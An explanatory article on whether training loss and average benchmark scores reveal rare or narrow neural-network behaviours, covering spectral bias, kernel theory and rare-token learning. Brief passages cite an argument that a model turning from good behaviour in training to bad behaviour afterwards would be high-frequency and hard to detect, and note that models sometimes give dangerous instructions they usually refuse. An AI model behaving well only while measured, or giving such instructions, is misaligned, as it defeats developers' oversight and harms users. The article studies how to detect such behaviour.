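# Whether training loss and average test scores reveal rare or narrow behaviours of neural networks

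## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as an image or text, and returns an output that depends on a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks that take in text and return a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour themselves and cannot fully determine it from the weights, so they measure it. They mostly track the loss, which is the average error on the training task, and the average score on standard tests.

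A network can learn a behaviour that appears on very few inputs. For example, it may answer ordinary questions well but answer one narrow kind badly or dangerously. If training loss and average test scores reveal such behaviours, developers have an easy way to detect them. Otherwise, a normal-looking training run and good test scores are weak evidence about unusual cases. According to one argument, these averages don't reveal such behaviours because of the order in which networks learn. Solid experiments support parts of this argument, but it depends on several terms, especially "frequency", that have more than one meaning.

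### Loss, gradient descent and the loss curve

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. Google's teaching page *Linear regression* gives a small example, in which a model with two adjustable numbers predicts the fuel economy of seven cars from their weight. Both numbers start at zero, so the model first predicts zero miles per gallon for every car. Squaring each car's error and averaging the seven results gives a loss of 303.71.

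Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated steps. At each step, it calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as each adjustable number changes, then moves each number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In the car example, the two slopes are −119.7 and −34.3 and the step size is 0.01, so the first step moves the adjustable numbers from zero to 1.20 and 0.34. The loss drops to 170.84, and four more steps bring it to 42.17.

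Language models learn in much the same way, with millions or billions of weights instead of two. The error on a token is small if the model gave the actual next token a high probability, and large if it gave it a low one. With $\ell_i$ for the error on token $i$ and $N$ for the number of tokens, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i .$$

The aggregate loss is the loss averaged over a set of examples. Developers compute it on the training text (the training loss) and on text kept out of training (the validation loss). Neither average shows which examples the error came from. At the start of Google's example, the lightest car alone contributes 576 of the 2,126 points of squared error, more than a quarter, but nobody could tell that from the average of 303.71.

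A loss curve plots the loss against the number of training steps. It typically falls steeply at first, then more slowly, then flattens. Developers use it to check that training is going well. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, which describes how the company trained a language model with 3 billion weights, advises looking for a smooth decrease without wild spikes. It also warns against relying on the loss alone. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to predict, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable. Some changes that specifically affect mathematics or reasoning also "get washed away in the average loss".

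### Benchmark averages

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. MMLU, which Hugging Face used, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems. The result is usually one figure, such as the percentage of questions the model got right. An aggregate evaluation is any result that developers report as one average over many items. A slice is a defined subset of items, such as the questions on law, whose score they report separately.

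Benchmark scores can reveal a fault that is hard to see in a loss curve. During Hugging Face's main training run, a programming error gave different parts of the network the same random starting values. The loss curve looked fine, but benchmark scores were lower than expected, and the team could compare them with those of checkpoints from an earlier, smaller model. To find the cause, the team trained two smaller networks, one with the error and one without, before restarting the main run, which had reached a trillion tokens. The network with the error had a consistently higher loss, so the fault did affect the loss, but the team needed a comparison run to see it. The fault also held back the whole network, which makes it much easier to detect with an average than a behaviour that affects only a few inputs.

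### The frequency of a function

When a function's output is plotted against its input, a low-frequency function rises and falls slowly, and a high-frequency function rises and falls rapidly. Most functions mix frequencies, and Fourier analysis splits them into sine waves of different frequencies. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the example sin(x) + sin(2x), in which the second wave has twice the frequency of the first. A network trained on this target first produces something close to sin(x) alone and adds the faster wave later. This tendency to learn low frequencies first is called spectral bias or the frequency principle.

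Frequency also applies to inputs with many dimensions. An image of 784 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and frequency along one dimension measures how fast the network's output changes as the brightness of the corresponding pixel changes. If a function has strong high-frequency parts, a small change in input may cause a large change in output.

The frequency of the function is different from the frequency of the image, which is how quickly brightness varies from one pixel to the next. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that misconceptions about the two are widespread among researchers, and that a preference for low frequencies in the function does not automatically carry over to low frequencies in the image. In everyday English, "frequency" also means how often something happens. A behaviour that appears in one conversation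 in a million is infrequent in that sense, but its rarity alone doesn't show whether the function behind it varies quickly or slowly.

### Rare, localised and seldom sampled

A behaviour's occurrence rate is the fraction of training tokens, examples or queries that call for it or show it. A rare behaviour has a low occurrence rate. The rate means little unless we know which tokens, examples or queries were counted. For example, OpenAI cautions in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, its safety documentation for that model, that error rates on its test prompts do not represent average production traffic, because the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly.

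How often a behaviour occurs can depend heavily on the distribution of responses over which it is measured, as a habit of ChatGPT's shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more in their metaphors. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. According to OpenAI, users and employees noticed the habit, which had not appeared as a collapse in a test score or a spike in a training metric. The cause was a reward during later training that favoured creature metaphors, so the case is not direct evidence of what a next-token predictor's loss would show.

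A localised behaviour occupies a small region of input space, the set of all possible inputs arranged so that similar ones lie close together. Such a behaviour need not be rare. Correctly continuing the standard wording of a popular software licence concerns only a tiny region of input space, but training data are dense there because public code contains many copies of the licence. An uncommon figure of speech is rare but not localised, because it may turn up in text on any subject.

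A language model normally draws its answer at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the same query can produce different answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. They found that for many queries this probability is above zero but below 0.01. For example, models refused some requests for dangerous instructions on most attempts but gave useful instructions on a few.

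A low elicitation probability is easy to confuse with a low occurrence rate among queries. Suppose one query in a thousand always gets a bad answer from model A, while every query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a bad answer from model B. If each model is asked a million queries once each, both will give about a thousand bad answers. But repeating a query that got a bad answer will get another from A every time, and from B only about once in a thousand tries. To find the behaviour, a tester has to search for the right queries with A but can repeat any one query many times with B.

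### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Networks that learn by gradient descent fit the low-frequency parts of a function first.
2. Rare or localised behaviours are high-frequency parts of the function.
3. So networks learn them late.
4. So learning them barely moves the aggregate loss.
5. So average test scores miss them too.

The first claim has the most direct experimental support. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) gave the tendency one of its names, "spectral bias", in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, and *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) still describes it in the same terms. The second claim has already come up in debates about AI deception. According to AISafety.info's *What are inductive biases*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued that a sudden turn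 from good behaviour in training to bad behaviour afterwards would be high-frequency. A commenter on that page found the argument too vague.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Networks may not learn low frequencies before high ones under some conditions; Xu and colleagues write that they "often" do. A rare behaviour also need not be high-frequency. Rahaman and colleagues describe low-frequency functions as ones that "vary globally without local fluctuations", which gives a reason to count a narrow exception as high-frequency, but not something rare and scattered, like the uncommon figure of speech. Finally, high frequency implies late learning only if frequency determines the order, and the amount of relevant data could matter as much or more.

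The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a behaviour learned late has a small effect on the loss. A behaviour that matters for a tiny share of the tokens will usually have little effect on the average whenever the network learns it, while one that matters for a large share can change the loss visibly even if it is learned late. So the claim about the loss may well be true even if every earlier step in the argument is false.

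Benchmark scores do not have to follow the training loss either, because the two averages are taken over different material. A test made up entirely of questions about an uncommon subject will show a change on that subject that the training loss does not, but a general benchmark may contain no such questions. Evaluations also use far fewer queries than deployed models receive. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that estimating a behaviour's probability p by sampling may take on the order of 1/p samples. All of this holds regardless of when the network learned the behaviour.

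Experiments show that the overall loss can hide a change even when the change does not come late in training. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) followed an image classifier through training and tracked the loss on small groups of unusual images whose features pull the weights in opposite directions. The losses on these groups swung throughout training. The overall loss did not show the swings at first, because the groups are a small fraction of the data, but the swings grew until the overall loss spiked.

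Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that models often improve suddenly on particular groups of data during training, and that the loss obscures these gains because it collapses all variation into one number. A hidden breakthrough is a sudden gain of this kind that occurs while the aggregate loss stays flat or smooth.

In the sentence "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) scored language models on separate subsets of such sentences at successive points in training. The models learned agreement in a sequence of hidden breakthroughs, roughly in order of the distance between the related words. Accuracy alone was enough to reveal this sequence when measured separately for each subset. The study covers only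 English subject-verb agreement, with the distracting noun always in a prepositional phrase, and the paper describes strong conclusions about grammatical learning as premature.

### One obscure town

Suppose a language model answers questions about towns in a neutral, factual way, but warns users never to go to one obscure town when they ask about it. The model learned this from its training text, where the few passages that mention the town have the same warning tone.

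The behaviour matters for one training token in a million, meaning that a model with the habit predicts that token differently from an otherwise identical model without it. One user query in 100,000 is about the town. These are occurrence rates over two different distributions, and neither determines the other, because people ask chatbots about different things than they write about.

The case doesn't determine the behaviour's other properties. Its elicitation probability is how often a question about the town produces the warning, which could be every time or only occasionally. The behaviour looks localised because the relevant inputs all include the town's name, but whether that makes it high-frequency depends on how the network's output changes between this town and its neighbours in input space. The two rates also don't show whether the model learned the behaviour early or late in training.

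## Why networks learn slowly varying parts of a function first

A training step on one input also changes a network's outputs on other inputs. For example, a step that improves a language model's answer about one town also shifts its answers about similar towns. When a function varies slowly, neighbouring inputs mostly need the same correction, so steps on them reinforce each other and the network learns quickly. When it varies rapidly, neighbouring inputs often need opposite corrections, so the steps partly cancel and the network learns slowly. This is the basic reason for spectral bias, and for very wide networks it can be used to calculate exact learning speeds.

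### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel measures how far a training step on one input changes the output on another. With $f(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$ and $\theta_p$ for its weights, the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p} .$$

Each term multiplies one weight's effect on the first output by its effect on the second. The sum is large if the same weights push both outputs in the same direction, and zero if no weight affects both.

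*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates the kernel for a wide two-layer network whose inputs lie on a circle. Its units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For two inputs separated by an angle $\varphi$, the kernel is $(1+\cos\varphi)(\pi-\varphi)/4\pi$. This equals 1/2 when the inputs coincide, 1/8 when they are a quarter of the circle apart, and zero when they are on opposite sides. A training step on one point therefore changes the output there four times as much as it does a quarter of the way round the circle, and leaves the output on the opposite side unchanged.

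*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* derives the effect of the kernel on the error. Let $u(x)$ be the network's output minus the correct output. With a squared-error loss and step size $\eta$, gradient descent changes each weight by $-\eta\sum_i u(x_i)\,\partial f(x_i)/\partial\theta_p$, where the sum runs over the training inputs. To find the resulting change in the output on $x$, we multiply each weight's change by its effect on that output and add the results. For small steps, this gives

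$$\Delta u(x) = -\eta \sum_i K(x,x_i)\,u(x_i) .$$

In most networks the kernel changes as the weights change, but in a very wide network each weight moves so little that the kernel stays almost fixed, so the same equation holds throughout training.

With a fixed kernel, there are certain patterns of error across the training inputs that shrink at every step without changing shape. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the kernel, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of pattern $k$ determines how fast it shrinks. Each pattern corresponds to one mode of the target function. If $c_k$ is the size of the error in mode $k$, each step multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda_k$, so that after $t$ steps

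$$c_k(t) \approx c_k(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_k t} .$$

Every possible error on the training data is a sum of these patterns, and the network corrects each one independently of the others. The patterns are also at right angles to each other, so their squares simply add up. Apart from a constant factor, the squared loss is

$$L(t) = \sum_k c_k(0)^2\,e^{-2\eta\lambda_k t} .$$

A mode's eigenvalue determines when its share of the loss disappears, and the initial size of its error determines how large that share is. Mathematically, a slow mode's share does not have to be small.

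### How learning time grows with frequency

If the training data are spread evenly round a circle, the modes are sine waves that complete a whole number of cycles, $\kappa$, around it. For odd $\kappa$ from 3 upwards, Basri and colleagues find an eigenvalue of $1/(\pi^2\kappa^2)$, and the values for even $\kappa$ approach the same formula as $\kappa$ grows. Learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so it grows with the square of the frequency, and a wave with ten times the frequency takes about 100 times as long to learn.

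Learning time increases more steeply with frequency when the input space has more dimensions. For data spread evenly over an ordinary sphere, the time grows roughly with the cube of the frequency. In general, it grows roughly as $\kappa^d$, where $\kappa$ is the frequency and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input space (two for the circle and three for the sphere). In ten dimensions, doubling a high frequency would multiply the learning time by about 1,000. These rates change when the data are spread unevenly.

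Basri and colleagues tested the predictions by training networks on one wave at a time and counting the passes through the data needed to reduce the error to 5% of its original value. On the circle, the time grew as $\kappa^{1.94}$ for both a two-layer network and one with five hidden layers, and as $\kappa^{2.11}$ for a network with ten hidden layers and residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer. On the sphere, the exponents were 2.87 for a two-layer network and 3.13 for a deep one. The prediction held for the deep networks even though they had only 256 units per layer, far from the infinite width that the theory assumes. However, the tasks were very simple, and the paper leaves open how far such results apply to large practical systems.

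The same paper also reports training a network on the sum of two waves with frequencies of 4 and 14. The network fitted the slower wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole function after about 22,000. This is the predicted order, but the whole function took about 440 times as long as the slower wave, whereas the square law gives a ratio of about 12. The single-wave experiments are therefore much better evidence for the predicted rate.

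A higher frequency can have a larger eigenvalue than a lower one. Units in a network normally add a constant, the bias term, to their input. Basri and colleagues show that a two-layer network without bias terms has an eigenvalue of zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards, so it can learn a wave with four cycles but not one with three. The kernel determines the order in which a network learns frequencies, and frequency is a good guide to that order only for networks whose eigenvalues fall steadily as frequency rises.

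### A loss curve with two modes

A small calculation shows how this affects a loss curve. Suppose the target consists of two waves on the circle, one with 3 cycles and one with 30, and the network's output starts at zero. The slow wave initially contributes 9 to the squared loss and the fast wave 1. Let $\eta\lambda$ be 0.1 for the slow wave and 0.001 for the fast one, consistent with the square law.

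| Training step | Loss from the slow wave | Loss from the fast wave | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.000 | 1.000 | 10.000 |
| 10 | 1.218 | 0.980 | 2.198 |
| 20 | 0.165 | 0.961 | 1.126 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

The total falls by almost 9 in the first 20 steps and by only 0.3 in the next 80. On a plot of the first 100 steps, training would look almost finished, but at step 100 the network's output is still missing about 90% of the fast wave. The network needs about 30 steps to learn 95% of the slow wave and about 3,000 to learn 95% of the fast one.

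In this example, anyone who knows that a perfect network would reach zero can see from the loss of 0.819 that something is missing. But developers of language models don't know the lowest loss a model could reach, because text is partly unpredictable. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* that in many situations a significant high-frequency error remains after the loss has effectively flattened, an observation they attribute to earlier work by Luo and colleagues.

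A high frequency delays the fall in the loss without making it smaller, so how visible the fall is depends on how much the wave contributed to the loss at the start. With the same two speeds, if the fast wave initially contributed 0.001, its later disappearance would be almost impossible to see. If it contributed 9, like the slow wave, the change would be obvious, because the loss would level off at nearly half its starting value and then slowly fall to zero.

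### Sine waves and handwritten digits

Rahaman and colleagues tested the order of learning in a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units. They trained it on 200 equally spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. Training lasted 80,000 steps and used all the points at every step, so that random sampling could not affect the order. Every 100 steps, they used Fourier analysis to measure how much of each wave the network's output contained. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random starting positions for the waves.

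The network learned ten waves of equal height in order from low frequency to high. It kept this order in a second experiment, where the heights rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Because squared error depends on the square of the height, the fastest wave made up about 26% of the squared error the network had to remove, and the slowest about 0.3%. The unchanged order agrees with the kernel calculation, where the size of a mode does not affect the fraction learned after a given number of steps. The second experiment also shows that a component learned last can account for a large part of the loss.

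Rahaman and colleagues also tested how small changes to a trained network's weights affect its output. They trained the network on waves of equal height with frequencies from 10 to 50, then shifted all its weights a set distance in a random direction. Averaged over 100 random directions, the high frequencies in the output deteriorated much more than the low ones. They conclude that high-frequency components require finely tuned weights, and that only a small part of the space of possible weights produces them. The test supports this explanation of why networks learn low frequencies first, but it measures how fragile each component is after training, not the order in which the network learns them.

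Direct Fourier analysis is impractical for images, which have hundreds of dimensions or more. So the team took images of two classes from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and added noise of a known frequency to the correct answers. The noise was a wave that rose and fell as the overall brightness of the image increased. They then measured the network's error against the original answers. Low-frequency noise raised the lowest error the network reached, because the network learned the noise along with the digits. High-frequency noise had little effect on the lowest error, which the network reached early in training, before it had fitted the noise.

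In a further version, they built the noise from patterns that stand in for frequencies on the actual images, with more of the noise in the faster-varying patterns. The network fitted the true answers at about iteration 200 and learned the noise afterwards. From then on, its error against the true answers rose while the training loss kept falling, so the change from learning digits to learning noise could not be seen from the training loss alone. When Basri and colleagues randomly changed half the MNIST training labels, accuracy on clean test images similarly improved at first and then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels.

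Rahaman and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues with independently discovering, at about the same time, that networks learn low frequencies first. Xu's group later tested this finding, known as the frequency principle, with different types of network, loss functions and training methods. According to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, which Xu co-wrote, the same order appears with optimisers that differ considerably from ordinary gradient descent, such as quasi-Newton methods.

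Researchers still observe a preference for low frequencies. Ghosh and colleagues trained small networks, with two or three hidden layers of 64 or 128 units, to find functions that describe physical systems. The networks had to satisfy an equation with infinitely many solutions, given only the function's behaviour near one end and its value at a single point. They consistently found smooth solutions within a few percent of the exact or independently calculated answers. The kernel theory explains this preference. Among functions that fit the data equally well, a wide network starting from zero ends up with the one that has the smallest $\sum_k a_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $a_k$ is the amount of mode $k$ in the function. This sum heavily penalises modes with small eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. These experiments are evidence about which function a network ends up with, and only indirectly about the order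 in which it learns.

### Spectral bias in image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended the noise method to modern image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They altered the labels by moving some of the correct class's probability to the other classes, in an amount that varied from image to image as a wave of a chosen frequency. They then trained a classifier from scratch on the altered labels and measured its error on new images twice, once against labels altered in the same way and once against ordinary labels. A gap between the two errors showed that the classifier had begun to learn the wave.

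The classifiers learned waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but did not learn waves of high enough frequency at all in 250 passes through the data. In one example at an intermediate frequency, the classifier began to fit the wave at about pass 150. Wider networks learned a given frequency more easily.

This method changes the training labels, so the team also developed one for ordinary classifiers. They blended one photograph into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded the classifier's output at each step. They then used Fourier analysis to measure how rapidly the output varied along this path. For CIFAR-10, they followed 200 paths within each class and 200 between each pair of classes.

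During training, the output came to vary faster on paths between classes and more slowly on paths within a class. The difference was larger in more accurate classifiers. On ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are more varied, frequencies between classes also rose. Frequencies within classes fell for some types of network and rose for others, though more slowly than between classes. So a classifier can add sharp boundaries in one part of input space while smoothing its output in another, and a single average frequency would not show the difference. Most of the blended images are unlike anything in the training data, so the paths only partly show how the classifier behaves on real photographs.

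### Activation functions and architecture

The strength of the preference for low frequencies depends on the network's design, including its activation function, the rule by which each unit transforms its input (ReLU is one example). In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks with random weights. They calculated each network's output on a regular grid of inputs and measured the average frequency of the resulting function.

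Untrained ReLU networks almost always produced low-frequency functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve), Gaussian or sine activations, the frequency rose sharply as networks became deeper or their weights larger. Residual connections lowered the frequency, and gating, where signals multiply each other, raised it. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of weight size. Width made no difference. The paper distinguishes this preference for low frequencies from the order in which networks learn, because an untrained network hasn't learned anything. But it also found that a network's complexity before training was strongly correlated with its complexity afterwards.

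The preference affected what networks could learn. In one task, each input was a list of whole numbers, and the correct answer depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the answer change more rapidly as the sum increases. A ReLU network solved only the version with 10. It could reach perfect accuracy on the training examples for 7 and 4 but failed on new examples, so its failure to learn the rule showed up in testing but not in training accuracy. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the team adjusted the scale of the signals inside them.

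Ghosh and colleagues rank the activations in the opposite order, arguing that smooth activations such as tanh strengthen spectral bias, while ReLU weakens it because its sharp corner lets a network represent functions with kinks. In the kernel theory they review, the eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency for ReLU but exponentially for tanh, so tanh networks learn very high frequencies much more slowly. In their own experiments, ReLU also gave less smooth and less accurate results.

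Both rankings may be right, because they apply to different conditions. The kernel theory describes learning speed in very wide networks whose weights hardly change, while *Neural Redshift* varies the depth and the size of the weights. A calculation in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* suggests that larger weights reduce the disadvantage of high frequencies in tanh networks. In a network with one hidden layer, the error at frequency $\kappa$ influences the training of a unit roughly in proportion to $e^{-\pi\kappa/2|w|}$, where $w$ is the weight on the unit's input. Doubling the frequency from 1 to 2 reduces this influence by a factor of about 23 when $w$ is 0.5, but only about 5 when $w$ is 1.

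### Data on curves and encoded inputs

The frequency of a function also depends on the space in which it is measured. Rahaman and colleagues placed their data on a flower-shaped curve in a plane and trained a network to reproduce waves along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the high frequencies. A simple, smooth function of position in the plane can vary rapidly along such a curve. With 20 petals, for example, the distance from the centre rises and falls 20 times in one trip round the flower. The network receives positions in the plane, so a function that varies rapidly along the curve can still be easy for it to learn.

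Engineers use the same effect when they need a network to learn high frequencies. A Fourier feature network replaces an input $v$ with values such as $\cos(2\pi b v)$ and $\sin(2\pi b v)$ for several fixed values of $b$. A rapid wave in $v$ is then a simple multiple of one of the encoded inputs. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* describes how this encoding helped networks represent three-dimensional scenes, and notes that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use similar waves to encode each token's position.

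The review also compares how ordinary networks and networks designed for high frequencies solve equations from physics. In one example, an ordinary network failed to capture a rapidly oscillating solution, but a network that combined several slowly varying parts with built-in waves of suitable frequencies reproduced it accurately. Another remedy is to include the error in the function's slope, as well as in its value, in the loss. High-frequency errors then count for more, and the network corrects them sooner. The order of learning therefore depends on choices about the inputs and the loss as well as on the target function.

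### Networks whose features change

The exact rates at the start of this section assume a fixed kernel. In practical networks, the weights can move far enough during training to change the kernel, along with its eigenvalues and modes. Researchers call this feature learning, where features are the network's own internal ways of representing the input. A pattern that was slow to learn at first may become fast to learn once the network has developed a feature that makes it simple, much as encoding the inputs makes rapid waves simple.

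The single-wave experiments by Basri and colleagues and the tests on image classifiers show that networks can still learn low frequencies first without a fixed kernel, but they don't establish that the same rates apply. The choice of optimiser could also matter. Ghosh and colleagues expected Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, to weaken the bias in principle, but they did not see this in their runs. Rahaman and colleagues also used Adam when they observed networks learning low frequencies before high ones.

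None of these experiments tracks the frequency of a language model's output function during training. The closest is a test by Teney and colleagues on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They generated a 100-token sequence from each of 1,000 random settings of the model's weights and measured how far each sequence could be compressed. The sequences were relatively simple, and became more complex when tanh or sine replaced the usual activation function. But the model was untrained, so the test does not show the order of learning, and the compressibility of a text is not the same as the frequency of a function.

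Function frequency is also harder to define for language models because their inputs are tokens, which, unlike pixel values, have no natural distances between them. The first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and training determines which tokens end up close together. If two town names have nearly the same numbers, the model can treat the towns very differently only if its output changes rapidly between them. If training moves the names apart, a lower-frequency function can produce the same difference in behaviour.

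## How low occurrence in the data delays learning

The learning speeds in the previous section assume that training data are spread evenly over the possible inputs, but real data are uneven. A language model's training text may contain millions of passages about London and only a few about an obscure town. Scarcity slows learning independently of how fast the function varies, because gradient descent follows the slope of the average loss. Examples that make up a thousandth of the data get only a thousandth of the weight in that average, so they have little influence on each training step.

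### Dense and sparse regions of input space

Basri, Galun and colleagues calculated this effect in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), using the wide two-layer ReLU network they had earlier studied with evenly spread data. They let the density of the data, the share of training examples per unit of input space, vary. In the kernel equation, the correction at any point is a sum over the training inputs, and nearby inputs usually count most. A region with twice the density contributes twice as many terms, so the network corrects errors there about twice as fast.

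On the circle, the eigenvalue for a wave of frequency $\kappa$ in a region of density $p$ is proportional to $p/\kappa^2$, so the learning time is proportional to $\kappa^2/p$. The general formula for the time needed to learn the wave at a point $x$ is

$$T(x) \propto \frac{\kappa^d}{p(x)} ,$$

where $p(x)$ is the density at that point and $d$ is again the number of dimensions of the input space.

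If one wave on the circle has ten times the frequency of another and lies in a region with a hundredth of the density, the network takes 10,000 times as long to learn it. The higher frequency slows learning by a factor of 100, and the lower density slows it by another factor of 100. If the higher-frequency wave instead lay in a region with 100 times the density, the two effects would cancel and the network would learn both waves in about the same time.

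With uneven data, a network can therefore learn fine detail in a dense region before it learns a broad trend in a sparse one. Basri and colleagues trained a network on the sum of a slow and a fast wave around a circle, with many examples in one part and few in the other. The network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow wave well in the sparse part, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense part. Stopping training early is a common way to make a network learn the true pattern but not the noise. It is less effective on uneven data, because the network may learn the noise in dense regions before it learns the pattern in sparse ones.

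The evidence for the formula is strongest for data on a circle. Basri and colleagues prove that, when the density is constant within each of several regions, the number of steps needed to fit a wave of frequency $\kappa$ everywhere grows no faster than $\kappa^2/p^*$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $p^*$ is the lowest density on the circle. In training runs with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4, the learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89.

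For higher dimensions the formula is a conjecture. In experiments on the sphere, they made one half two, three or four times as dense in data points as the other, and the network learned the denser half 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. The effect was smaller than predicted, which they attribute to the experiments being sensitive to how the points were sampled. They also calculated the kernel of a network of depth 10 and found that its patterns of error looked the same as those of the two-layer network. This predicts the same dependence on density for deep networks, but it comes from a calculation, not from measured training times.

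The density effect arises because the ordinary loss gives every example the same weight, so dense regions dominate. Changing the loss can remove this effect. In *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022) weight each example roughly by the inverse of the local density. They prove that a wide two-layer network then learns each frequency at almost the same speed as with evenly spread data, provided the weighted examples represent the whole input space accurately enough.

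They tested this on 1,140 unevenly spaced points on the circle, with nine waves to learn. The low-to-high order was clearer with the weighted loss than with the ordinary loss, which does not guarantee that order when data are uneven. It is unclear how to apply this remedy to text, because inputs without natural distances between them have no obvious density.

Density is also different from occurrence rate. The occurrence rate of a localised behaviour is roughly the density of the data in its region multiplied by the region's size. Data are dense around the wording of a popular software licence, so the formula gives no reason to expect scarcity to delay learning there. The formula does not apply directly to an uncommon figure of speech, which has no region of its own.

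### Rare tokens and the choice of optimiser

Counting how often each token occurs measures rarity without using distances. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studies how a token's frequency affects how quickly a model learns to predict it. The paper treats each possible next token as a class, as an image classifier treats each kind of object.

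Their simplest calculation gives every class its own adjustable number and the same kind of error. If $\pi_k$ is the occurrence rate of class $k$ and $\alpha$ is the step size, the distance between its number and the correct value after $t$ steps is

$$w_k(t) = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k(0) .$$

The most common class limits the step size, because steps much larger than $1/\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is that class's share of the data, make its error grow. For example, if the most common class makes up 10% of the data, the step size can be about 10, and a single step removes that class's error. At the same step size, each step removes only a thousandth of the remaining error for a class that makes up 0.01% of the data, so removing 95% of that class's error takes about 3,000 steps.

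In this calculation, a low occurrence rate slows the learning of a class and reduces its weight in the average loss, whereas a high frequency only slows learning. A single rare class is therefore learned late, and learning it changes the loss curve little unless its error per example is very large.

When many classes are rare, slow learning on them can together keep the average loss noticeably high. Word use roughly follows Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common word occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one, so thousands of rare tokens together make up a large share of any text. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens by occurrence rate into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the text. With stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, the model made little or no progress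 on the rarest groups. This kept the average loss high, although a delay on any single rare token would not have visibly changed it.

Adam made progress on all ten groups. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight). A weight that mainly affects a rare class has a small gradient because the class is rare, and the division largely cancels this out. Kunstner and colleagues found that sign descent, a simpler method that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, performed similarly to Adam.

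An experiment on modified MNIST digits tested whether uneven occurrence rates caused the delay. It kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each, made by copying images and putting a barcode in the corner. On the original digits, gradient descent and Adam both reduced the loss to zero. On the modified set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. These runs used all the data at every step, so the delay cannot have come from rare examples missing from random batches.

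Kunstner and colleagues also prove the difference for an idealised case in which every class has its own input, unrelated to the others. With very small gradient descent steps, the loss on class $k$ falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$, so a class that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. With sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate independent of $\pi_k$. They acknowledge that this case favours sign descent. Their experiments mainly concern training loss, although the GPT-2 model showed similar behaviour on validation text.

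Later work shows that the advantage depends on the data and on how the network represents its inputs. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a simple model that predicts each token from the one before it. In this model, sign descent with a well-chosen step size scales better with problem size than gradient descent if occurrence rates fall no faster than under Zipf's law, and worse if they fall faster.

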